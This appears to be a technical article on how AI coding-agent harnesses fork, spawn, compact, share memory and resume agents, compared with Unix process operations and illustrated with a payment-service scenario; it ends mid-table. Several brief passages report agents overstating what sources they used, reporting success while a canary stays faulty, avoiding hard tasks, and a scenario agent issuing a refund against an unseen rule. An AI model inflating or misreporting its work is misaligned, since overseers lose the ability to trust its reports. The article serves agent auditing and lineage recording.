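| | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
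| Cache write, per million tokens | $10 | $5 | $12.50 |
| Cache read, per million tokens | $0.20 | $0.20 | $1 |
| Fork, first request | $0.02 | $0.02 | $0.10 |
| Fork, first request if the cache has expired | $1.00 | $0.50 | $1.25 |
| Fresh start, first request with the files | $0.50 | $0.25 | $0.63 |
| Fork, 20 requests | $0.40 | $0.40 | $2.00 |
| Fresh start, 20 requests | $0.69 | $0.44 | $1.58 |

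The fork starts far cheaper, but it has twice as much text to reread each time. The two costs are equal when

```
n = R × (w − r) / (r × (H − R))
```

The break-even point is 49 requests on Fable 5.2, 24 on Opus 5.5 and between 11 and 12 on GPT-6 Astra, after which the fresh start is cheaper. If the fresh agent needs only 10,000 tokens of files, the fork is cheaper only for the first five requests on Fable 5.2, two on Opus 5.5 and one on GPT-6 Astra. If it needs everything in the history, the fork always costs less. Anthropic's claim that a fork is cheaper for tasks needing the same context is right for short tasks and for tasks that use most of the history, but a long task that needs only one file may be cheaper with a fresh agent.

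If the cache expires, the fork has to write all 100,000 tokens to it again, and in this example the fork then costs more than the fresh start however many requests follow. Claude Code's forks use the five-minute cache lifetime by default, and Anthropic counts it from the start of a request, not from the end of the response. A fork that spends six minutes running tests may therefore have to write its whole history to the cache again, unless another instance has used the same cached text in the meantime.

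Starting several forks at once can also waste money, because a cache entry becomes available only when the first response that created it begins. If A's cache has expired and B and C start together, the user pays full price for the same history twice. When a workflow starts many agents with the same beginning, Claude Code delays all but the first for up to five seconds so that they can use the first agent's cache.

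### Where the comparison with fork() fails

A Unix program checks fork's return value to determine whether it is the parent or the child. A model has only the text in its context, which is identical in an exact copy, so the harness has to add text that distinguishes the two. The preamble in deepagents and the isolation instruction in Claude Code serve this purpose. This is less reliable than testing a return value. A model will usually follow the added text, but it could still continue its parent's task, because the copied history contains far more text about that task than about the new one.

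Another difference is how much each relies on files. Two processes can change the same files on disk after a fork, and so can two forked agents. But much of a Unix program's working state is in memory, which fork copies, whereas a coding agent does most of its work in files. Copying the agent's conversation gives each agent its own record of what it has read, but both still change the same files.

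In the payment-service example, B and C both inherit A's reading of the code that sends charges. If B edits that code, C's history still contains the old version, and C might overwrite B's change or test a mixture of the two fixes. When Claude starts a fork, it can request a separate git worktree (a second working folder for the same repository) for the fork's edits. This is optional, so a record only of A forking B and C does not show whether their test results were independent.

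Two copies of a process with the same memory and inputs normally do the same thing, apart from effects of timing, but two copies of an agent usually don't, because the model chooses each token at random from a set of weighted possibilities. Even if A had given B and C identical instructions, they might have written different fixes. The Agent Client Protocol's proposal uses this randomness to regenerate a response. The editor forks just before a prompt and sends the same prompt again. The randomness is useful for trying several solutions, but it also means that reconstructing what B did requires B's own transcript as well as the fork point and the task.

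### What the second agent should inherit

Bengre and Curme advise developers to decide whether to copy the conversation based on the new agent's job. A worker that continues the supervisor's task should inherit the conversation. If the supervisor has traced an error to one function, for example, a worker without the conversation would have to find the evidence again. A reviewer should receive only the work and the criteria for judging it, because if it saw the supervisor's diagnosis, it could start from that conclusion and not move far enough away from it.

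They apply the same reasoning to two other jobs. A research agent with a self-contained question doesn't need the conversation, and forking several to run in parallel would copy the history into each one. A memory agent, which picks out decisions and preferences worth saving, needs the conversation because that is what it analyses.

The mistake in the payment provider's guide shows why the advice about reviewers is plausible. A forked reviewer would have the seven-day figure in its history as an established fact, and might approve a fix that reuses a reference number on the third day. D gets only the patches, so it has more reason to look up the limit. But D also lacks the logs, and could reject a sound patch because it doesn't know what problem the patch solves. A better task message might fix this, if A can work out which facts D needs without also passing on its own conclusions. Isolation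 also doesn't correct mistakes in the sources, so if D looks up the limit in the same guide, it will find the same wrong number.

Measurements that would settle the question are missing. Bengre and Curme say that forking can be faster and cheaper than isolation, but they report no timings, costs or error rates, and neither does Anthropic in its documentation of forks. The nearest experiment is older and tests something slightly different. Chickmagalur Nanjundappa and Maaheshwari (2025), in *Context Branching for LLM Conversations*, built ContextBranch, a system that treats a conversation somewhat like a software repository. It has four operations:

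- Checkpoint saves the conversation so far and computes an ID from its contents.
- Branch makes a full, separate copy of a checkpoint, which can then grow without affecting the original.
- Switch changes which branch the model receives.
- Inject copies chosen messages from one branch into another.

A checkpoint's ID is derived from its contents, so saving an identical history again returns the existing checkpoint. This avoids duplicate storage, but it also means that separate saves of the same history share an ID. Inject puts the chosen messages directly after the checkpoint and before the receiving branch's own messages, so someone reading the history later may find the last message to arrive near the beginning.

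The experiment used 30 purpose-written software-engineering conversations. Each began with five or six exchanges about a problem, continued with three irrelevant digressions of three exchanges each, and ended with a new question about the original problem. GPT-4 answered the final question under two conditions. In the linear condition, it received the whole conversation, an average of 31 messages. In the branched condition, the digressions were on other branches, so it received an average of 13 messages. A separate GPT-4 session graded both answers from 1 to 10 without being told which condition produced each.

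| Criterion | Linear | Branched |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 8.93 | 9.00 |
| Accuracy | 9.03 | 9.07 |
| Focus | 8.70 | 9.10 |
| Use of earlier context | 7.37 | 7.87 |
| Specificity | 8.27 | 8.33 |
| Overall | 8.46 | 8.67 |

The overall gain of 2.5 per cent was statistically significant (p = 0.010), as were the gains in focus and use of earlier context. Twenty conversations improved, nine stayed the same and one got slightly worse. The largest gain was 13.2 per cent. In one conversation with that gain, the developer wanted a simple way to break up 600 lines of badly organised code, but the linear answer also discussed a database migration and real-time notifications, which came from the digressions.

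In this experiment, irrelevant messages made answers less focused but barely changed their accuracy. That is modest evidence for keeping side work out of the main conversation, which is what the first users of `session/fork` wanted. A forked agent also inherits its parent's digressions along with the useful material. The experiment doesn't show that a new agent benefits from inheriting a history, because no condition started without one, and deleting the digressions would have produced the same 13 messages without branching. GPT-4 graded its own answers, and the conversations were artificial. The version tested dates from January 2024, so newer models may be harder to distract.

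## Starting a fresh agent and replacing an agent under the same identifier

In the payment-service example, A starts D, the reviewer, gives it two patches and asks it to find faults in them. D has none of A's conversation, so the nearest Unix operation is posix_spawn, which starts a different program in a new process. Later, the harness replaces A's history with a summary and A continues under its old identifier, much as a process keeps its PID when it calls exec. A parent–child record doesn't show that D started fresh or that A's history was replaced.

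### What a fresh subagent receives

In Claude Code, every subagent that isn't a fork gets a fresh start. Anthropic lists what its context contains when it begins, and most of the list has a rough counterpart in posix_spawn:

| What the subagent receives | Where it comes from | Nearest counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The subagent's definition, plus details such as the working directory | The program file |
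| Task message | The launching agent writes it | The argument list |
| Project instructions | Files named `CLAUDE.md`, both the user's own and the project's | Environment variables |
| Git snapshot | The repository's branch, status and recent commits when the subagent starts | None |
| Preloaded skills | Reusable instruction files that the definition names | Libraries that the program loads at startup |
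| Names of other agents | Agents in the session that the subagent can message, if any have names | None |

The subagent doesn't receive the conversation, any skills the launching agent has already used, or the notes that Claude Code keeps about a project between sessions. Two built-in subagents, Explore (which searches code) and Plan (which does research for a plan), also start without the project instructions or the Git snapshot. For example, Explore starts without a project rule to ignore the `vendor/` folder unless the launching agent repeats it in the task message.

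A new process or agent can inherit things that nobody explicitly passed to it. A spawned process has its parent's open files by default. Similarly, a fresh subagent starts in the main conversation's working directory and can use tool servers the session is already connected to.

The comparison is weakest for the task message. A Unix argument can contain something the parent has computed, but most programs accept only certain arguments in a fixed format. A task message is free text, written by the launching model with that model's whole history in context. If A mentions in the message that one patch relies on the provider's seven-day limit, D starts with the mistake from the guide even though the harness copied none of A's history.

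### The task message as evidence

The task message is therefore the main evidence of what information D had about A's work at the start. The rest of D's initial context would be much the same for any reviewer started in that repository at that moment, whatever A had found. If D approved a patch because of the seven-day figure, an investigator should look for the figure first in the task message and then in the files D opened.

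The user's own request is an unreliable way to instruct a subagent. A user can make Claude Code use a particular subagent by typing `@` and its name, but Anthropic explains that Claude still writes the task message. If the user asks for a review and adds that refunds are off limits, Claude may leave that restriction out of the message.

A usable record of a subagent needs the text of its system prompt (or a hash, a short fingerprint of the text), its list of tools and its model, because the name of its definition doesn't determine these either. Claude Code detects edits to a definition file within seconds and uses the new version the next time it delegates, so two subagents called `reviewer` in one session can have different system prompts. The launching agent may also choose a different model for each subagent, and a subagent gets fewer built-in tools in the background than in the foreground.

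Even a complete record of the starting context can go out of date, because A can send D corrections while D is working, and D treats them as part of its task. If the definition gives its subagents a permanent memory folder, a fresh agent also starts with up to 200 lines of notes from earlier runs in its system prompt.

Whether a log contains the task message depends on the product and on how the operator collects the log. OpenAI documents a Codex log item for calls between agents, with a field for the sender's thread and optional fields for the new thread and the prompt. If Codex fills in both optional fields, the item records the task message as well as the parent–child link.

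Claude Code writes each subagent's transcript to a file, but an application that runs Claude Code as a component and saves only its message stream gets a less complete record. According to Anthropic's *CLI reference*, the stream omits a foreground subagent's text and thinking unless the application sets the `--forward-subagent-text` flag. According to Anthropic's *Modifying system prompts*, the stream also omits "system reminders", which Claude Code uses to insert the project instructions into the conversation. To see them, an operator has to log the raw requests to the model.

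### Skills marked "context: fork"

If a skill's author adds the setting `context: fork`, Claude Code runs the skill in a separate subagent. Despite the name, this subagent starts without the conversation and receives the skill's text in place of a task message. Anthropic calls this a "forked subagent", the same term it uses for a subagent that copies the whole conversation.

Anyone who reads "fork" in a Claude Code log or settings file therefore has to find out which kind of fork it means. In the payment-service example, if D ran from a skill with this setting and an investigator took it for a true fork, they would wrongly conclude that D had the guide's seven-day figure from its first step.

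The skill file may also not show everything the subagent received. One of Anthropic's example skills summarises a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code. Before the subagent starts, Claude Code runs commands that fetch the change, the comments and the list of changed files, and puts their output into the skill's text. The file contains the commands but not their output, so running them again a week later could produce a different task.

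### Replacing the history with a summary

When a conversation approaches the limit of what the model can take in, or when the user types `/compact`, Claude Code compacts it. It replaces the history with a structured summary and then reloads some of the earlier material. What comes back depends on how it first entered the context. The table combines the rules in Anthropic's *Context window* with a fuller list that Anthropic published earlier:

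| Text in context | After compaction |
|---|---|
| System prompt | Unchanged, unless the developer has supplied a new one in the meantime |
| Project instructions in the main folder, and saved notes | Claude Code reloads them from disk |
| Instructions for a subfolder or for certain files | Gone until Claude next uses a matching file |
| Skills already used | The first 5,000 tokens of each, up to 25,000 in total, starting with the most recent |
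| Files already read or edited | Up to five, starting with the most recently modified; a file over 5,000 tokens comes back only as a path |
| Everything else | The summary, plus any messages that Claude Code left unsummarised |

An agent that has used six skills of 6,000 tokens each would get back the first 5,000 tokens of five of them and nothing from the oldest.

In the payment-service example, the developer's condition that a fix must be ready first was an ordinary message, so A probably keeps it only if the summary includes it. If the condition had been in the project's main `CLAUDE.md`, Claude Code would have reloaded it in full. Nobody has modified the guide lately, so it may not be among the five files that Claude Code rereads. A could then be left with the mistaken "seven days" in the summary and no sign of where the number came from.

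The files that come back may differ from the ones A first read. If B has edited the charging code in the same folder, Claude Code may load B's version into A's context. A record of what A had in context when it sent the refund would need to include this second reading.

Compaction resembles exec because the agent keeps its identifier while its contents change. But exec discards all of the old program's memory, while compaction summarizes the history it replaces, so the agent keeps many of its conclusions, including any wrong ones. The nearest Unix equivalent would be a program that saves notes to a file and then calls exec to restart itself with that file as an argument. Even then, the program's code would determine what to save, whereas a model writes the summary and may choose differently each time. The exec operation in *Quine* is closer to Unix exec because it clears the agent's memory.

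Compaction can also be partial or repeated. A Claude Code user can pick a message and summarise only what comes before it or only what comes after. If the harness later compacts the whole conversation, the new summary is partly a summary of the old one, and the developer's condition has to be kept in both. A lineage record therefore needs to identify which messages each summary covers.

Claude Code's `/clear` command empties the context completely, but it starts a new session. Session IDs thus behave almost the opposite way from PIDs under exec, since the ID changes when the agent loses its whole context and stays the same when it loses only part. Anthropic notes that the new session keeps any name the user gave the old one, so a log organised by session name would join two conversations that may have nothing in common.

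The logs show that a compaction happened, but not what the summary left out. Claude Code records the compaction in a subagent's transcript, with the number of tokens in context beforehand, and a resumed session opens at a row labelled "Conversation compacted". Codex emits a log item when it compacts a thread, but in OpenAI's documentation the item contains only an ID. To find what was omitted, an investigator would have to compare the summary with the original messages. Those messages may still be in Claude Code's transcript file, although it doesn't reload them when a session resumes. The comparison is harder with Codex because part of the compacted history is encrypted.

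It is hard to say how much agents lose in practice. The documented rules specify which kinds of text come back, but not how often summaries or task messages drop or distort an instruction. The token count before compaction measures only how much text went in, so it can't show whether an important instruction survived. A useful test would place known conditions at different points in a long history, compact it, and check whether the agent still follows them. The same test could compare a subagent that has the full history with one that has only a task message.

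### Changing the model or the instructions

Exec replaces a program and its memory together, but an agent harness can replace the model or the history separately. Compaction usually changes the history and keeps the model and system prompt. Changing the model while keeping the history has no good equivalent in Unix, because a new program generally couldn't interpret the old program's memory. Any model can read a transcript, so the new model continues from messages that are labeled as its own but were written by a different model.

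Each of these changes keeps the identifier and the history:

| Event | What changes | For how long | What shows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is overloaded and Claude Code has a fallback | Model | The current turn, in the main conversation | A notice |
| A safety filter flags a request in Claude Code | Model | Until the user switches back | A notice in the main conversation's transcript |
| A program starts a Codex turn with another model | Model | That turn and later ones | The request that started the turn |
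| A user resumes a Codex thread with another model | Model | Until the next change | A warning, and a one-time instruction to the new model |
| A user resumes a Claude Code session under another agent definition | Tool restrictions and model | Until the next change | The command that resumed it |
| A developer resumes a Claude Code session with a new system prompt | System prompt, but only after the next compaction | Until the next change | Raw request logs |

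The safety fallback can change the model without anyone asking. According to Anthropic's *Model configuration*, when the filter flags a request to Opus 5.5 as a cybersecurity risk, Claude Code sends it to Opus 4.8 instead. This can happen on a session's first request, because the project instructions and Git status may contain security material. By default, a subagent also switches without asking, and the main session stays on its original model. If D's review of the payment code triggered the filter, D could finish on a different model from the one recorded for A's session.

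Model settings are also weak evidence of which model ran. The short name `sonnet` selects Sonnet 5.5 on Anthropic's own service but Sonnet 4.5 on Amazon Bedrock. A session that began on Haiku 4.5 can resume on Haiku 5.5 if the user's saved setting is just `haiku`. A scripted run returns the full names of the models it used in the `modelUsage` field, and a lineage record should include them. The record should also list which requests each model handled, since the model can change between turns.

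Resuming a session under another agent definition changes less of its context than one might expect from the new name. Anthropic says a session started with a particular definition keeps that definition's tool restrictions and model when it resumes, unless the user picks another. If Claude Code can't find the definition, it shows a warning and continues the session with the default tools. An agent that began as a read-only reviewer could then have tools for editing files, while keeping the same session ID and a history of only reading them.

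The system prompt is the easiest of these to misread. Claude Code records it on a session's first request and normally reuses that copy until the next compaction. Suppose the developer resumes A with an added rule against issuing refunds. The model would not receive the rule until the session compacted, so if A issued a refund before then, it would look from the resume command as though A had broken the rule. Developers can turn this recording off so that a new prompt takes effect on the next turn, but the request then can't reuse the session's prompt cache, and some models also lose their reasoning from earlier turns.

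When the delayed prompt arrives, Claude Code replaces the instructions and most of the history at the same point, under the same session ID. This is probably Claude Code's closest match to exec, although the model and the summary carry over.

When a rule has to change during a session, Anthropic recommends putting the new instruction in the conversation. The developer can include it in the next message or have a hook (a script that Claude Code runs at set points) insert it, for example as a statement that the workspace is now read-only. But text from a hook is a system reminder, so an application that saves only the message stream would have no record of the change.

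### Copying a history into a different kind of agent

Letta Code, another harness for coding agents, combines a fork with a replacement. According to Letta's *Subagents*, a new subagent starts with a copy of the main agent's conversation by default but runs with its own system prompt, tools and model. If the main agent sets `fork_context: false`, the subagent gets only the prompt.

In Unix terms, this is a fork followed by an exec, except that the copied memory survives the exec. A correct description of the subagent needs two entries, one for the source of its history and one for its prompt, tools and model. Recording only the fork would suggest that the two agents were identical at the start, while recording only the new system prompt would suggest a fresh start.

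The combination also loses most of the price advantage of an ordinary fork, because a subagent with a new system prompt or model can't use the parent's prompt cache.

One of Letta's own examples defines a security reviewer with tools for finding and reading files. Unless someone turns off the default copying, this reviewer starts with everything the main agent has already concluded. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* recommends a fresh start for reviews, as do Bengre and Curme. If D were a default Letta Code subagent, its reviewer's prompt would not show that the seven-day figure and the developer's agreement to a refund were in its history.

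Letta's identifiers aren't enough to determine how a subagent is related to the main agent. On Letta's cloud service, a fresh subagent runs as a temporary conversation linked to the main agent, and its receipt has a conversation ID instead of a new agent ID. On a developer's own machine, the same kind of subagent runs as a separate agent. The main agent can also use an existing agent as a subagent by giving its ID, and that agent brings its own memories. In that case, a "spawned" edge would misstate the subagent's origin, since the subagent existed before the task and may even be older than the main agent.

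## Agents that share memory, files or a transcript

In the payment-service example, B and C start with separate copies of A's history, but they may edit the same files while they run. Clone lets a Unix program choose which resources a new task shares, but agent harnesses seldom put these choices in one call. Separate features, each with its own rules, determine whether two running agents share a transcript, a folder, long-term memory, a terminal or a message channel.

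### Transcripts and folders

According to Anthropic, if a developer resumes the same Claude Code session in two terminals without forking it, messages from both interleave in one transcript. Suppose the developer asks for a fix in one terminal and tests in the other. Both agent instances have the same session ID, so someone reading the transcript could take a test result from one terminal as evidence about the fix in the other. To prevent this, a record has to show which instance wrote each message.

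Resuming a session that is still running in the background, however, normally connects the terminal to the existing agent instance, so no second instance writes to the transcript.

Claude Code's subagents have their own transcripts but edit the same files as the main conversation, unless they have their own worktrees. A subagent's definition can specify a worktree, but the subagent may not get one. In an experimental feature called agent teams, one session leads several others, called teammates. When the feature is on, a subagent that Claude gives a name usually starts as a teammate. Anthropic says such a teammate works in the main session's directory even if its definition specifies isolation.

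Claude Code has no general protection against two agents editing the same file. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* warns that they will overwrite each other's work and advises giving each agent different files.

### Long-term memory

In Anthropic's hosted agent service, a memory store is a collection of text documents that several sessions can open as a folder. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, a session can have up to eight stores, each either read-only or writable. The service saves each change as a new version and labels changes made by an agent with that agent's session.

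Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* says that agents can use one store at the same time without overwriting each other. The documentation, however, describes an optional check. A program that updates a memory through the API can include a hash of the text it last read, and the service rejects the update if the text has changed since. The documentation doesn't specify whether this check also covers edits that agents make with their file tools.

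Letta's *Shared memory* guide for its API describes memory blocks, pieces of text that a developer can attach to several agents. When one agent changes a block, the others see the change immediately, which is about as close as agents get to the shared memory of threads. The risk depends on how an agent makes the change:

- `memory_insert` adds text and is safe for several agents at once.
- `memory_replace` changes one passage and fails if another agent has already altered that passage.
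- `memory_rethink` rewrites the whole block, so the last agent to write wins.

For cloud-hosted agents, Letta's *Shared memory* page describes Git repositories instead. Each agent has its own copy, and others can get its changes only after it commits and pushes them. Letta Code also lets a user hold several conversations with one agent at once. Letta (2026) explains that the conversations share the agent's memory, much as threads have separate stacks but the same memory.

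### Terminals and messages

Hermes, an agent harness from Nous Research, gives each subagent its own terminal session, but those terminals may run in a shared environment. Nous Research's *Subagent Delegation* states that sharing an environment doesn't transfer ownership of processes. A test server, for example, belongs to the agent that started it, and Hermes kills it when that agent finishes. Unix normally keeps an orphaned process running and gives it a new parent.

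A Hermes subagent can keep a process alive by handing it to its parent with a sentence explaining what the process is for; reporting the PID isn't enough. After a handoff, one agent has started the process and another owns it, so a record needs to name both. The operating system may not be able to identify either agent, because Hermes runs parallel subagents as threads, and the processes they start can trace back to the same PID.

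Agents share the least when they communicate by message. Each Claude Code teammate has a mailbox file, and Claude Code copies messages from other teammates into the recipient's context. Neither the sender nor the recipient sees the rest of the other's conversation. Claude Code removes the team folder containing the mailboxes when the session ends, so an investigator would have to find the messages in the transcripts. Teammates also share a task list, and Claude Code locks a file while one of them claims a task so that two can't claim the same one. This lock doesn't protect the files that the task involves.

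### A lost update

Suppose A has saved an entry about the payment provider in a memory store that B and C both use. The entry gives the guide's mistaken seven-day limit for reference numbers and a timeout of 30 seconds. B tests the provider and finds that the limit is one day. C reads the logs and finds that the timeout is 10 seconds. Each then rewrites the whole entry:

| Step | Entry afterwards |
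|---|---|
| B and C both read the entry | 7 days, 30 seconds |
| B rewrites it with the right limit | 1 day, 30 seconds |
| C rewrites it with the right timeout | 7 days, 10 seconds |

B's correction is gone, although neither agent got an error and both transcripts show a successful write. Two threads that each add one to a shared counter can lose an update in the same way. *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) describes a small test in which four agents wrote to one entry at the same time, and some of their work silently disappeared in all 20 trials.

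The usual remedies for threads would also work here. A lock would prevent C from reading the entry until B had finished with it. A version check would make C's write fail because the entry had changed, and C would have to read it again. Private copies would preserve both corrections until someone combined them. Letta's `memory_replace` would also keep both, because B and C changed different lines.

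Even when each entry is protected, an agent can still act on an old value. A thread that rereads a shared variable gets the current value, provided the program synchronises its threads properly. An agent often has no reason to reread, because the old value is still in its history. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents working on one Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that runs an organisation's services. A repair agent lists the services running a faulty version and starts fixing them. Meanwhile, another agent reads the version of one of these services and sets up a trial copy, or canary, on that version. The repair agent then fixes everything on its list, but the canary still runs the faulty version because it was never on the list.

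Both agents report success, and the canary keeps the faulty version. If either agent had finished before the other began, the canary would have ended up on the correct version. The two agents never changed the same object, so Anthropic's advice to give each agent different files would not have helped.

### Testing the remedies

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, tried locking a file that its agents used to coordinate. Twenty agents slowed to the throughput of two or three and spent most of their time waiting. Some failed while holding a lock, and others changed the file without taking one. Cursor later reported that better prompting didn't help. Version checks were more robust, but the agents, which had no leader, still avoided difficult tasks.

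Lyu and colleagues measured the alternatives on ten pairs of office and cluster-repair tasks, which they designed so that the two agents would conflict. They ran each pair ten times with each method:

| Method | Canary case | Canary correct? | Average speed, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 50.2 s | Yes | 1 |
| No coordination | 31.8 s | No | About 1.5 |
| Locks | 53.1 s | Yes | 1.04 |
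| Version checks, restarting the whole task on a conflict | 63.7 s | Yes | 0.93 |
| Notifications | 32.8 s | Yes | 1.4 |

Without coordination, only 13 per cent of runs ended correctly. Locks were slow because agents read widely at the start and then blocked each other, and runs averaged 0.81 deadlocks. Version checks used 1.83 times as many tokens as running the agents one at a time, because each restart threw away finished work.

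Lyu and colleagues devised the notification method, which ranks the agents at the start. When one agent changes something that a lower-priority agent has already read, the system notifies the lower-priority agent, which decides whether the change matters and repairs only the affected work. In the canary case, the repair took one command. The method used 15 per cent more tokens than running the agents in turn, and in five of 100 runs an agent misjudged whether a notification was relevant. Because every pair was built to conflict, the results don't show how often agents conflict in ordinary work.

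Version checks do better if a conflict costs one write and not the whole task. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, built a system called STORM that remembers which version of each file an agent has read. If any of those files has changed, STORM refuses the agent's next write and returns the current text with a list of what changed. They tested it on 16 code repositories, with a manager dividing the work among up to four agents. The table gives the average percentage of tests passed per repository:

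| Model | One agent | Private copies, merged at the end | STORM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.4 | 63.8 | 82.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 75.3 | 57.4 | 70.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.2 | 44.0 | 63.2 |

STORM had a higher average score than private copies with all three models, but beat a single agent only with Sonnet. It still passed more tests in total than a single agent with every model, because its gains came mainly from large repositories. Allowing eight agents with Sonnet instead of two raised the average to 87.1 and the cost from $199 to $429.

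Cho and Lee (2026), in *AgentRoom*, had agents claim files before writing to them. If N agents each pick one of K files at random, the chance that at least two pick the same file is

```
1 − (1 − 1/K) × (1 − 2/K) × … × (1 − (N − 1)/K)
```

If each agent picks one of five files at random, the chance that at least two pick the same file is 20 per cent for two agents and 81 per cent for four. Real agents probably collide more often, since agents sharing a task tend to need the same files.

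In the main experiment, two Sonnet 4.6 agents had ten minutes to build a financial ledger of at least 15 files, and another Sonnet session graded the result from 0 to 1. When the agents worked in separate folders and the merge kept the later version of each file, the average was 0.456, below the 0.544 of one agent working alone. The second agent's `server.ts` had silently replaced the first's. A shared folder scored 0.575, and a shared folder with claims, messages and instructions for using them scored 0.669. The advantage over separate folders is statistically clear (p = 0.003), but the groups were too small to tell how much the claims contributed. Quality fell with more than two agents, unlike in STORM, perhaps because the task was smaller.

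AgentRoom also merges simultaneous edits character by character, using a conflict-free replicated data type (CRDT), which is designed to keep every edit and make all copies end up the same. But if two agents insert incompatible versions of a function, both stay in the file and the code may not compile. *CodeCRDT* (2025) used the same kind of merging, and its agents coordinated by watching the shared files. According to Cho and Lee, its results ranged from 21 per cent faster to 39 per cent slower, depending on the task.

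Keeping every change works when the changes are compatible. *Contract-Coding* (2026) gives the example of one agent adding a width to an interface while another adds a colour. When claims conflict, keeping them all can be worse than letting the last writer win. When Khan's agents all wrote to one shared text, the final text contradicted itself in every run if the system kept every contribution, and in 85.6 per cent of runs if the last writer won. The same policy of keeping everything might leave both "7 days" and "1 day" in the provider entry.

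### Information that passes between siblings

With a version check, the provider entry would have this history:

| Version | Content | Written by | Read by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 days, 30 seconds | A | B, C |
| 2 | 1 day, 30 seconds | B | C |
| 3 | 1 day, 10 seconds | C | E |

Another developer starts agent E a week later in a separate session. If B's test of the provider turns out to be wrong, an investigator needs to follow the one-day figure from B to C to E. No parent–child edge connects any two of these agents, because B and C are siblings under A and E is in a different tree.

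Adding an edge from B to C would misstate where C came from and give C two parents. If B later read version 3, B and C would each be the other's parent. A write followed by a read is therefore a different relation from descent. Recording it requires the identity of the shared object, its versions, which agent instance wrote each version, and which instances read it. A message between teammates is the simplest case, with one version, one writer and one reader.

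Lyu and colleagues use two other relations from database theory. In the first, two agents write the same object, and the order of the writes determines what survives. In the second, one agent changes something that another has already read, as in the canary case. No information passes between the agents in that case, but the record still has to show that one of them acted on an old version.

Access to a shared object is easier to record than use, but an access record shows only that two agents could have exchanged information through the object. Letta can list the agents attached to a block, but a developer can attach or detach agents at any time, so the current list may not show which agents were attached last week. Anthropic's memory stores can only be attached when a session starts, so the list is reliable for the whole session.

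Writes are also easier to trace than reads. Anthropic's stores label each version with a session, although one session can contain several agents and the service may delete older versions after 30 days. Reads appear only as ordinary tool calls in the session's event log, so an investigator has to work out which version was current at the time. STORM keeps the file versions each agent has read because its conflict check depends on them.

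A read log has to cover the whole session, because agents often refer to material they fetched in earlier steps. In one of Khan's experiments, only 26.1 per cent of the references that agents made at a given step were to something they had fetched in that step. The log for the whole session covered 99.8 per cent of what agents said they had used, but the agents overstated what they had used. An LLM judge rejected 32 per cent of their claims, and a human annotator rejected 49 per cent. A read log can therefore show that C had B's figure in context, but not that C relied on it.

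Shell commands are another gap, because one command can read or change many files without listing them. Lyu and colleagues' system therefore doesn't let its working agents use the shell directly. A separate agent builds tools for them, each of which declares what it reads and writes. Agents limited to these tools solved 63 of 71 cluster-repair tasks, while an agent with an ordinary shell solved 45. Part of the gain came from the tool list, which grew over the tasks and gave later agents hints about what to check.

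## Resuming a session and restoring a checkpoint

An hour after the crash in the payment-service example, the developer resumes A's session, and A continues under its old identifier. Fork and exec can't resume a process that has ended, because both act on a running process. When a process ends, the kernel frees its memory and can later give its PID to an unrelated process. The program can continue after that only if something saved its state beforehand. CRIU (Checkpoint/Restore In Userspace), first released in 2012, is a common Linux tool for saving and restoring that state.

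### Checkpointing a Unix process

CRIU saves a process and its descendants to files and can later create equivalent processes from them, on the same machine or another one. It saves the contents of memory but only references to most open files, so when it restores the process, it checks that each file is still the version the process had open. By default, it kills the original process after saving it. The manual calls the option to leave the original running "pretty dangerous", because that process could delete files or change network connections that the checkpoint depends on.

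Some processes can't be saved at all. According to CRIU's *What cannot be checkpointed*, these include most programs that use a hardware device, because part of their state is in the device. Graphical programs whose state is partly in the display server can't be saved either. Nor can a process under a debugger, because CRIU and the debugger need the same kernel interface and only one can use it at a time. File locks and connections to processes outside the saved group, including live network connections, need special options. When the operator sets the option for live network connections, CRIU by default blocks their traffic between the save and the restore, so the only effect on the other side is a delay.

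A restored process gets its old PID back. The kernel normally assigns the number after the last PID it used, so CRIU sets the kernel's record of that last PID to one below the number it wants and then calls clone, as CRIU's *Pid restore* explains. *CRIU and the PID dance* (Reber, 2019) describes the goal as making the restore as transparent as possible, but CRIU's *What can change after C/R* notes that the process's start time, socket IDs and usage counters may all differ.

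The new start time causes a problem for CRIU itself. CRIU can save time by storing only the memory that has changed since the previous checkpoint, but it must first confirm that the PID still belongs to the same process. It does this by checking that the process started before that checkpoint. A restored process always fails this check because it started after the checkpoint, even though it is a continuation of the same process. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a system for saving and restoring agents' environments, gets around this by changing the recorded time of the checkpoint. This is safe because Planarian performed the restore and has a record of which checkpoint the process came from.

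### Continuing, rewinding and branching

Agent software has three operations that return to saved state, and product names don't separate them clearly:

| Operation | Identifier | Where the agent continues from |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code `--resume`, Codex `thread/resume` | Same | The latest saved point |
| Claude Code `/rewind` | Same | An earlier prompt that the user picks |
| Codex `thread/rollback` | Same | The point before the last N turns |
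| LangGraph "replay" and "fork" | Same thread, with a new fork in its history | An earlier checkpoint |
| Claude Code `--fork-session`, Codex `thread/fork` | New | The copied history |

Resuming a session adds to its history, while rewinding removes some of that history from the agent's context. The log therefore needs to show which messages are no longer in the context. According to OpenAI, Codex's `thread/rollback` drops the last N turns from the context in memory and records a rollback marker in the thread's stored log. If the developer rolled A back by one turn after the refund, the refund would no longer be in A's context. Without the marker, someone reading the log would assume it still was.

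Resuming a Codex thread doesn't update its "last updated" time, which changes only when the next turn starts.

LangGraph is LangChain's framework for writing an agent's work as a graph of steps. LangChain says resuming from an earlier checkpoint always creates a new fork in the history, even if the developer changes nothing. One thread can therefore contain several branches, and the thread's identifier doesn't show which branch an action belongs to.

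Claude Code's `/rewind` can restore the files, the conversation or both. Claude Code makes a checkpoint before each user prompt and keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent. Anthropic says a rewind doesn't undo some changes, including those made by shell commands and most subagents. A rewind also usually misses edits from other sessions. If the developer rewound A to a point before it started B and C, B's and C's edits would remain in the folder, but A's history would no longer mention B or C. The parent–child edges from A to B and C would still be correct.

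### What Claude Code reloads

Claude Code reloads the conversation when a user resumes a session, but much of what surrounded the conversation is gone or has changed. The main rules, from Anthropic, are:

| State when the session ended | After resuming |
|---|---|
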